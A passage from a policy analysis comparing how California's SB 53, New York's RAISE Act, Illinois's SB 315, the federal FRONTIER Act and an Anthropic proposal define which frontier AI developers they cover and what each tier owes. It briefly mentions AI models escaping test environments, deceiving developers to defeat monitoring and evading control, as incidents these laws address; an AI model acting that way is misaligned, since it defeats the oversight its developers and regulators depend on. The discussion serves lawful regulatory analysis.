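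He also objected that the bill covered too much, because it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He asked for rules informed by evidence on how AI capabilities were developing, but did not propose a different trigger. He appointed a group of experts, whose report by Bommasani and colleagues came out in June 2025.

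Newsom was right that a small model can be dangerous, but that is a weak reason to leave large ones unregulated, because a legislature can regulate the most expensive models first and add a rule for small biological models later. His complaint about basic functions is stronger against a bill as demanding as SB 1047, since a developer whose large model proved harmless would still have paid for the protocol and the yearly audit.

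On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. It also has a revenue test, so its main duties reach fewer companies than a compute threshold alone would. The statute's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledge his earlier point that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and state that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The biggest change from the vetoed bill is in developers' duties, which are mainly to publish and report information. SB 53 has no general ban on releasing a dangerous model.

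### SB 53's three definitions

The codified text, available from Counsel Stack, builds its trigger from three terms:

- A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations".
- A **frontier developer** is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and who has used or intends to use that much compute on it.
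- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, "together with its affiliates", had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

SB 53 covers only foundation models, which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model trained only on virus genomes would not qualify, however much compute it used. SB 53 also has no counterpart to the executive order's lower compute threshold for biological models. It therefore doesn't cover the small, specialised model in Newsom's veto message, which is not a foundation model and falls below the law's compute threshold.

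The words "initiated" and "intends" mean that a company is bound from the start of a large training run, before it has finished or sold the model. SB 53 therefore applies earlier than the EU's duties, which depend largely on a developer placing a model on the market.

The compute total covers the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes. A developer that spent 7 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and be covered. Unlike the European Commission's guidelines, the definition does not say whether to count compute used to generate artificial training data, so two careful engineers could calculate different totals for the same model.

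The revenue test has no such technical difficulty, but it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A frontier developer that launches its first product in March 2027 and takes in $3 billion by December would not become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2028. Similarly, a large frontier developer whose annual revenue falls below $500 million stays in the upper tier until the following January.

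Revenue counts whether or not it comes from AI. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A corporation therefore cannot escape its duties by moving its AI research into a subsidiary with no income, which closes one loophole from the first section. An investor without control is not an affiliate, so Nvidia's investment in SSI would make SSI a large frontier developer only if it gave Nvidia control of the company.

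In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue test to the existing compute threshold to avoid burdening smaller start-ups. Late in the negotiations, in September, legislators raised the revenue test to $500 million and created the lower tier for other developers above the compute threshold. This brought labs with no revenue, which the July definition of "large developer" had left out, under some of the law's duties.

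### Which duties fall on which tier

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | no duty | write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days |
| Report when releasing a model | contact details, release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions | summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
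| Internal use | no regular report | send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Serious incidents | tell the state within 15 days, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | nothing further |
| Public statements | make no materially false or misleading claim about catastrophic risk | make none about following the framework |
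| Whistleblowers | do not silence or punish safety staff who report dangers, and tell them their rights | run an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to whoever used it |
| Civil penalty under the Act | none | up to $1 million per violation |

The lower tier's duties are light. Most companies already publish everything the basic release report requires on an ordinary product page. The duty also applies only on release, so a lab that keeps its model for its own staff does not have to publish a report.

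The duty to report incidents applies even to an unreleased model, but the definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control and theft of a model's parameters count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The July 2026 escapes from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic would not have qualified as loss of control unless someone was hurt. An episode in which a model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring can qualify without an injury if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

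The last row of the table may matter most. SB 53's penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so the Attorney General cannot use it to fine a lower-tier company that hides an incident. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue a company in either tier, but the Act otherwise gives a lab below the revenue line little reason to fear breaking the rules.

The maximum penalty, which the legislature cut from $10 million to $1 million, is small for the companies that do face it. At the rate of its third-quarter revenue in 2026, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes and would reach the $500 million revenue threshold in less than five days.

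### A company that fine-tunes another's model

The start-up in the earlier sections fine-tuned a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations. However one counts, its total stays well below 10^26, so SB 53 doesn't apply. The law is harder to apply when the open-weight model is above the threshold, for example if it took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the start-up used another 10^22 to fine-tune it on legal documents.

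The modified model is a frontier model because its compute total includes the original run. Whether the start-up is a frontier developer depends on the clause about compute that "the person has used, or intends to use". The natural reading is that the start-up must have used more than 10^26 operations itself. It used one twenty-thousandth of the original run's compute, so it would be exempt under that reading.

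A cautious lawyer might still worry, because the amount of compute a person must have used depends on the definition of a frontier model, which includes the original training run without specifying who carried it out. On this wider reading, the full 2 × 10^26 operations count toward the start-up's total.

On the wider reading, the start-up would owe only a basic release report, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. But a retail chain with $2 billion in sales that fine-tuned the same model on its product catalogue would count as a large frontier developer because of its revenue. It would have to write a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state regular summaries, and it could be fined up to $1 million.

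The legislature is very unlikely to have wanted that. In its findings, it wrote of tracking the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the main targets as companies that harness "an extraordinarily high amount of compute power". A court would probably choose the natural reading. But SB 53 leaves companies to work out the answer from its definitions, whereas SB 1047 had a numerical threshold for fine-tuning and the EU has its one-third rule.

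The natural reading also leaves a gap. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 3 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer. SB 53 also has no rule for distillation, so a company that trains a small model on a frontier model's outputs counts only the compute for its own training.

### How New York's trigger changed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started with a different trigger. The bill introduced in March 2025, published by the New York State Senate, defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or any model distilled from such a model, however much compute that took.

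The duties applied to a "large developer", defined as one that had trained at least one frontier model with a compute cost above $5 million and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. The bill exempted universities doing academic research. It also counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for purposes such as training and testing, so a developer could not have avoided the duties by keeping a model in-house.

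Because of these spending tests, the distillation clause mainly affected companies that were already large developers. A company that distilled a rival's frontier model for $6 million would have created a frontier model of its own, but it would have had no duties under the Act until it had trained about 17 of them. Without the clause, a large developer could have released a distilled version of its flagship model free of the Act's duties.

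According to PYMNTS, IBM and Meta objected that the bill would place unworkable burdens on small developers. Alex Bores, the assembly member who sponsored it, replied that it would apply only to companies spending at least $100 million to train frontier models. The bill's text supports Bores, because a company with a small training budget could not meet the spending threshold, although one with few staff and no sales could.

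New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". The signed version still applied to developers with more than $100 million in compute spending, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

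Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* traces their passage from January. They repealed and replaced the whole article. The new definitions, on the New York State Senate's website, repeat California's almost word for word, including the $500 million test and the rule on affiliates. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

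Four imaginary companies show what changed between the bill of March 2025 and the final law:

| Company | Bill of March 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab with no revenue that has spent $300 million on runs above 10^26 operations | full duties | lower tier |
| Lab with $50 million in revenue that reaches 10^26 operations for $90 million | exempt | lower tier |
| Company with $2 billion in revenue that reaches 10^26 operations for $90 million | exempt | upper tier |
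| Company that has spent $120 million distilling rivals' frontier models, with no run above 10^26 | full duties | exempt |

The cost floor would have excluded more developers as computing got cheaper. Once an H100 rented for less than about $1.44 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million, and the bill would no longer have covered a developer that trained only one such model. New York kept those developers covered by removing the floor, but it gave up full coverage of labs that spend heavily before they sell anything, and all coverage of companies that only distil.

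The amended law also differs from California's in its administration. The state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, can write further rules. According to BillTrack50, a bill-summary service, large frontier developers must file disclosure statements and help pay to run the scheme.

### Illinois keeps the trigger and adds an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind and the first to require outside audits. The act uses the same $500 million revenue test, and the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies the act binds.

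Only large frontier developers need an audit, so a well-funded lab with no sales would not need one. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 would qualify on 1 January 2028, so its audit duty would begin at the end of March.

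According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor under the Act must have shown expertise in the safety of frontier models and have no financial conflict of interest. The audit report must assess whether the company substantially complies with the Act and whether its internal controls work. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted version of the report, and send both to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General.

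The audit is less intrusive than a licence. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audit's purpose as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. An auditor can therefore catch a developer that promised a test and skipped it. If a company promises very little in its framework, it can pass the audit while taking considerable risks.

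Legislators in the other two states had considered requiring audits but dropped the idea. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required them from 2030, and New York's bill of March 2025 would have required them as soon as it took effect. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, New York dropped its requirement during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. Illinois legislators also faced strong lobbying, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join it. Both companies have revenues so far above $500 million that they could not have expected the size test to exempt them.

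Illinois's maximum penalty is higher than California's. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a local report from before the signing, puts it at $3 million per violation and reports that large frontier developers must file disclosure statements and pay fees, as in New York. Both Illinois and California require large frontier developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine lists this as an advance on California's law.

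Other states may follow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

### California's first year and the review of the definitions

Of the three laws, only California's SB 53 has been in force for nearly a year, since January 2026. Compliance is difficult to measure from outside because each large frontier developer publishes its framework on its own website, and the law does not require the state to keep a public list of which developers are in which tier. Private companies also rarely disclose their revenue or training compute, so if a company has published nothing, an outsider can't easily tell whether it is breaking the law or is too small to be required to publish.

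A published framework is weak evidence that SB 53 has changed anything, because California's legislature found in 2025 that the major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily. SB 53 made them binding. A large frontier developer that breaks its own framework, or misleads the public about following it, now risks a penalty, though only the Attorney General can bring such a case.

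Incident reports, employees' reports to the Attorney General and summaries of risks from internal use are also exempt from California's public records law. Starting on 1 January 2027, the emergency services office must publish an annual report on incidents, with the information anonymised and combined, so readers should learn something about the incidents but not which developers had them.

The California Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year. It took comments until the end of May 2026 on whether to change any of the three terms, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for its first recommendations. The department can only advise, and any change needs a new statute. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the scope by regulation. The European Commission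 has more freedom to change its own threshold.

The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and comments from academics, industry and open-source developers. It must also ask whether a developer can tell before training if it will be covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check it.

Numerical triggers meet these criteria better than judgments about capability, mainly because a developer can forecast its compute before a run. Revenue gives less early warning, since a company may start training in one year and find in the next that it has changed tier. Outsiders can easily check a listed company's revenue, but they can check a private company's only with its cooperation.

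The statute also gives the department a purpose for each definition, and "large frontier developer" should apply to "well-resourced frontier developers". SSI has no revenue but is well resourced in any ordinary sense, so the department would have good grounds to recommend adding spending or funds raised to the revenue test. It could also recommend a capability test, which the Assembly committee's analysis expressly allows for.

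### Which of the six kinds of developer the states bind

Google and Meta each earn more than 200 times the revenue threshold, so their status depends only on compute. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, was below the compute threshold. But the chips that Meta's AI lab had at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 operations in about three days, so it is very unlikely that either company is still below it. OpenAI and Anthropic are in the upper tier on any plausible figures. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2025 alone was more than twice the revenue threshold.

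SSI enters the lower tier as soon as it begins a run of more than 10^26 operations. It then has to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it does not need a release report until it gives outsiders access to a model. If it has not yet begun such a run, these laws do not apply to it.

Mid-sized developers have fewer duties under these state laws than under the AI Act. A company that trained only models the size of Mistral Large 2 would have none. DeepSeek would also have no duties for a highly capable model trained with less compute than the threshold, and these laws don't let the states designate such a model individually, as the European Commission can.

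SB 53's definitions have no exception for academic work, so universities fall outside the law mainly because a training run of 10^26 operations costs too much. A large private research university often has more than $500 million in gross revenue, counting tuition, grants and hospital income. If such a university trained a frontier model, California might treat it as a large frontier developer. New York's original bill avoided this result by expressly exempting academic research.

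| Developer | Status under the three laws | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Diversified companies (Google, Meta) | upper tier, almost certainly | nothing short of staying below 10^26 |
| Labs with high revenue (OpenAI, Anthropic) | upper tier, with yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | a fall in revenue below $500 million |
| Well-funded lab with no product (SSI) | lower tier once it begins a run above 10^26 | a full calendar year's revenue above $500 million |
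| Mid-sized or foreign open-weight developers (Mistral, DeepSeek) | exempt on the older estimates of their compute | a larger run, after which revenue decides the tier |
| Start-up that fine-tunes | exempt on the natural reading | a court that counts the original developer's compute |
| University groups | exempt in practice | a run of about $125 million |

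## The FRONTIER Act: three tiers set by compute, revenue and spending

The three state laws put a well-funded lab with no sales in their lower tier, but a federal draft from June 2026 would not have covered it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft for comment before introducing a bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

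Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how AI systems are built, and imposed binding duties on large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The states use the same figure, but only for their upper tier. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the federal draft also put a revenue threshold in its definition of an ordinary frontier developer. A lab with no revenue could therefore have trained any number of models above 10^26 operations without having any duties under the draft. One critic called this the "Ilya loophole", after SSI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

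On 23 July, seven weeks after the draft came out, Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. It would override the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws. It has no revenue floor in its lowest tier, and it adds a spending test to the tiers above.

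### The three tiers and how to measure them

The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) work like this:

- A **frontier developer** has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations.
- A **large frontier developer** has also had more than $50 million in revenue *and* at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months.
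- A **very large frontier developer** has had more than $5 billion in revenue *and* at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period.

The revenue and spending thresholds are three-year totals, so the revenue test for the middle tier averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of the states' threshold. Companies must recalculate their totals on the first day of every month. The developer in the previous section, which earns $3 billion from a product launched in March 2027, would not become large in California until January 2028. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would probably become large on 1 April 2027 if it had spent enough.

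Spending counts as soon as the company pays or owes it, regardless of how its accounts record it. A lab that buys $1.2 billion of chips for training would meet the spending threshold at once, although its accounts would spread the cost over several years. The definition covers development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, but it doesn't mention serving customers. A company that uses the same chips for covered work and for serving customers has to divide the cost between them, and the Act gives no method for doing so. This won't matter for the biggest companies, but one with $1.5 billion in total AI costs could be above or below the threshold depending on how it divides them.

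The bill also counts the revenue and spending of affiliates, but it defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this omits a parent that owns a lab directly. California's definition doesn't have this gap. The omission is probably a drafting mistake, but Congress should fix it, because a corporation could otherwise argue that its directly owned research lab has no revenue of its own.

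### What each tier owes

Every frontier developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report covers the model's intended uses, restrictions, languages and kinds of output. It must also include any risk assessments made under the developer's safety framework, though developers in the lowest tier may have none because they don't need a framework. Using a model in-house does not count as a release, nor does giving it to outsiders mainly so they can develop or test it.

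A developer in any tier must also tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. California allows 15 days. The federal definition of an incident is also broader, covering loss of control even if nobody gets hurt and any unauthorised access to a model's parameters. The July 2026 escapes from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have qualified, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control". The penalty can reach $1 million per violation per day and, unlike California's, applies to the lowest tier.

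Large frontier developers would also have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, so a company could not satisfy the law by promising very little. An independent auditor would check every year whether the company had followed its framework. The company would also send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

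Large developers also have to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee, starting a year after enactment or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. This is somewhat like a licence, except that the Under Secretary doesn't have to approve anything. A privately held company must name every owner of 5 percent or more. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies that have filed, which California's law does not require.

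The licences in the bill are for evaluators. A very large frontier developer must hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Under Secretary and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the evaluator reports on whether the company's precautions are adequate. The bill defines precautions as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a harder test than the Illinois audit, which mostly checks whether a company keeps its own promises.

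If the evaluator recommends changes, the company has 14 days to say what it has done or plans to do in response. The evaluator then gives the company an opinion on whether that is enough, and the company must pass the opinion on to the Under Secretary. The bill penalizes companies that refuse access or fail to reply. It does not directly require them to make the changes, although the Under Secretary's regulations could.

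### How much of the loophole is closed

Suppose a lab has spent $3 billion on AI development in three years and trained a model above 10^26 operations, but has sold nothing. It has spent three times the threshold for a large frontier developer, but the definition also requires passing a revenue test, which the lab fails. It therefore stays in the lowest tier, and would even if it had spent $30 billion.

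| Duty | Does the lab owe it? |
|---|---|
| Report serious incidents within 72 hours, including those with unreleased models | yes |
| Obey an emergency order | yes |
| Publish a report on a new model | only when it releases one |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | no |
| Undergo a yearly audit | no |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use | no |
| Register and disclose its owners | no |
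| Hire a licensed evaluator | no |

This improves on both the June draft and the state laws because the lab now faces a fine if it hides an incident. But in a year with no release and no incident, the lab files nothing, not even a notice to the government that it has passed the compute threshold. The most important duty it escapes is probably the summary of internal risks, since a lab with no product uses its models only internally.

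A company must meet both a revenue test and a spending test to enter the bill's upper tiers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes those tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures", which suggests that spending alone brings companies in. The revenue threshold is low enough that labs with small sales and large budgets still enter the middle tier. The spending test excludes companies that have plenty of revenue but do little AI development.

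The table compares five hypothetical companies under the state laws and the federal bill. Each has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and its revenue is spread evenly over the three years.

| Three-year revenue | Three-year AI spending | Tier under the state laws | Tier under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $3 billion | lower | lowest |
| $60 million | $3 billion | lower | large |
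| $6 billion | $400 million | upper | lowest |
| $4.5 billion | $12 billion | upper | large |
| $30 billion | $40 billion | upper | very large |

The first two rows differ only by $60 million in sales. A lab that earned $10 million a month from its first product would close that gap and enter the middle tier after six months. The gap remains for as long as a lab sells nothing, and by July 2026 SSI had sold nothing for about two years.

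The bill also leaves "gross revenues" undefined, which could matter a good deal for such a lab. A lab with $1 billion in the bank at 4 percent interest earns $120 million in three years, more than twice what the middle tier requires. Accountants normally keep interest separate from a technology company's revenue, while US tax rules on "gross receipts" include it. If the Under Secretary or a court counted interest as revenue, much of the loophole would close by accident.

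The revenue test seems to add little in the middle tier. Size tests usually spare companies that can't afford to comply, but a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can pay an auditor. A lab without customers does pose less risk of misuse by customers, but its model can escape its control, or thieves can steal it, before anyone has bought access. Removing the revenue condition from the middle tier would bring in the $3 billion lab and still leave out the company in the third row.

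### The emergency power

The bill's strongest provision, which applies to all three tiers, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

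The Secretary starts with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. A company that disobeys faces fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who wilfully disobeys could go to prison for up to 10 years.

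The bill therefore has two triggers in sequence. The Secretary can act only on models that meet the compute threshold, and whether an order is justified then depends on the danger the model presents. A small biological model would fall outside the definitions however dangerous it was, as it would under California's law, so the Secretary would need another law to stop it.

An order also covers modified versions of the suspended model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, which closes the distillation gap that California's law leaves open. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. If the model is open-weight, an unaffiliated person who downloaded it before the order and fine-tunes it independently doesn't appear to be bound.

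### Who has to raise the alarm

The Secretary can act only on what the department knows, and the tiers affect what it learns. A licensed evaluator that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only very large frontier developers have to hire such an evaluator. By one count, about five developers are in that tier.

Below that tier, nobody has this duty. A large developer's yearly auditor checks compliance with the framework, but the bill does not require the auditor to report a dangerous model. Incident reports go to the Under Secretary, who must review them but need not pass them on. Suppose the $3 billion lab finds in its own tests that an unreleased model can design a dangerous virus. No one has stolen the model or lost control of it, so there has been no incident to report. The Secretary could suspend the model that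 day but would have no reliable way to learn about it.

The department also couldn't easily investigate on its own initiative. It can order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, but the bill gives it no general power to demand documents from a smaller one or inspect its premises. The bill doesn't protect employees who report dangers, although they can submit confidential incident reports, as any member of the public can.

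One practical reason to limit the evaluators to the top tier is that the organisations that would do this work have yet to get licences, and too few may qualify at first. To allow for this, the bill delays the duty to hire an evaluator until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client, and it requires congressional auditors to report each year on whether there are enough. But a duty to warn the government costs much less than a permanent evaluator. Congress could extend that duty to the auditors of large developers, and require every frontier developer to report alarming test results, without creating any new organisations.

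### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary could raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending figures by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review them every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

In this review, the Under Secretary is supposed to set each figure so that it covers the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. But the Under Secretary cannot lower the compute threshold, which would be the obvious correction if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability from 10^26 operations to 4 × 10^25. One critic of the bill has therefore asked for a power to lower the threshold.

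The restriction also means that only Congress can close the gap for labs without revenue. An Under Secretary who thought the $3 billion lab belonged in the middle tier could not reduce the $50 million figure to zero.

Raising the compute threshold could have large side effects, because both upper tiers and the emergency power depend on it. If it rose to 10^27 operations, about $1.25 billion of computing at the prices used so far, developers whose largest run fell below that would no longer have to report incidents, and the Secretary could no longer suspend their models. An official who only wanted to reduce paperwork would do better to raise the revenue and spending thresholds.

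The case for letting the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them is that a lower threshold would expose new companies to heavy fines, and their managers to prison, on the decision of an official the Secretary appoints. Raising a threshold only relieves companies of duties. Fixed thresholds also cover more companies as budgets grow, so a regulator who wants to keep the law narrow will need to raise them more often than lower them. The sponsors clearly want a narrow law. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte promises developers "clear rules of the road", and his cosponsor Scott Franklin argues that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

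If Congress wants to keep control over who the law covers, it could let the Under Secretary lower a threshold subject to a congressional veto, much as the European Parliament can object when the Commission changes the EU threshold. A threshold that can't be lowered as the technology changes seems the wrong choice for the emergency power in particular, because covering too few developers is a worse error there than covering too many.

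Nat Purser, policy director at AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, supports the bill despite having had concerns about the June draft. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Purser calls the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal so far but still wants some changes to the text.

### Where the bill stands, and the Senate's version

The FRONTIER Act is a long way from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology, the day it was introduced, with no further action by early September. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

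Senators Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a separate bill. In early September, sources cited in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) thought the senators might introduce it within a week and considered it the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft that the public had not seen.

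*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the Secretary of Commerce could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models and that the draft would override state AI laws.

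None of this identifies the trigger for the duty of care, which could apply to anyone who trains a large model or only to a few companies with billions in revenue. Without a published text, nobody outside the talks can tell whether a lab like SSI would owe it. By the end of September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the two parties had not agreed on a bill and that any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the November election.

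### Where the six kinds of developer fall

| Developer | Tier under the FRONTIER Act | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Diversified companies (Google, Meta) | very large, almost certainly | a much higher spending threshold |
| Labs with high revenue (OpenAI, Anthropic) | very large, almost certainly | a much higher spending threshold |
| Well-funded lab with no product (SSI) | lowest, once it begins a run above 10^26 | more than $50 million in revenue, if it has spent $1 billion |
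| Mid-sized or foreign open-weight developers (Mistral, DeepSeek) | exempt on the older estimates of their compute | a larger run, after which spending probably decides the tier |
| Start-up that fine-tunes | exempt on the natural reading | a court that counts the original developer's compute |
| University groups | exempt in practice | a run of about $125 million |

For Google and Meta, only the spending test is in doubt. Renting as many chips as Meta's AI lab had at the end of 2025 would cost about $16 billion a year at the price used earlier. Over three years at that size, Meta would stay under $10 billion only if less than about a fifth of the total went to development. OpenAI's computing commitment for 2026 alone is five times the top tier's spending threshold. Anthropic very likely meets the test too, since it spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in half a year, though the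 part that served customers wouldn't count.

A low-cost developer could train frontier models for years without leaving the lowest tier. At $125 million each, eight runs of 10^26 operations add up to $1 billion, not counting salaries and failed experiments. A company like DeepSeek could therefore do two such runs a year and never need a framework or an audit. The bill covers foreign companies that do business with the United States, but American officials would struggle to collect a fine from a developer in China with no assets they can reach.

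The spending test helps a retail chain that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model and a rich university that trains its own, both of which California's law might treat too harshly. Neither spends close to $1 billion on AI in three years, so under the FRONTIER Act they fall in the lowest tier at worst.

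## Anthropic's proposal and its leaked bill: a lower compute line with a size test

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act all apply from 10^26 operations. In June 2026, one of the companies they are aimed at proposed a threshold ten times lower. Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a paper on what governments should require of the most advanced developers. It would cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

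- It develops AI models that take more than 10^25 operations to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year in "AI-derived revenue", *or* spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The EU uses the same compute figure, but a small European developer above it must meet the full duties unless it can show that its model is weak. Anthropic's proposal has no lower tier, so a small developer would have no duties at any level of compute, not even to report accidents.

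A covered developer would test its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. It would publish a safety framework, certify every year that it had followed it, and publish a risk report at least every six months. It would also need an outside evaluator, a security programme that can withstand spies and disloyal staff, and regular penetration tests of its systems.

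### What the "or" does for a lab without revenue

Anthropic's test covers a lab that spends $1.5 billion a year on research and sells nothing, because spending alone is enough to meet it. If the test required both revenue and spending, the lab would be exempt until its sales passed $500 million, however much it spent.

The difference matters because the lab would have to publish a risk report every six months, covering the models it offers to outsiders and "any substantially riskier models the developer deploys internally". A lab with no product uses its models only internally, and neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act would require it to report regularly on them.

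The table applies three tests to five hypothetical companies: Anthropic's test, a stricter version of it that requires both revenue and spending, and the FRONTIER Act's test. It assumes that each company's figures stay the same for three years and that both texts measure spending the same way.

| Largest training run | AI revenue per year | AI research spending per year | Anthropic's test | Revenue AND spending required | FRONTIER Act |
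|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | none | $1.5 billion | covered | exempt | lowest tier |
| 2 × 10^26 | $100 million | $800 million | exempt | exempt | large |
| 3 × 10^25 | $600 million | $300 million | covered | exempt | exempt |
| 3 × 10^25 | $100 million | $200 million | exempt | exempt | exempt |
| 2 × 10^26 | $10 billion | $15 billion | covered | covered | very large |

The second row shows that a lower compute threshold doesn't always make a rule broader. Anthropic's spending test requires $1 billion in a single year, while the FRONTIER Act's middle tier requires $1 billion over three years. The company in that row would need a safety framework and a yearly audit under the FRONTIER Act but would have no duties under Anthropic's proposal.

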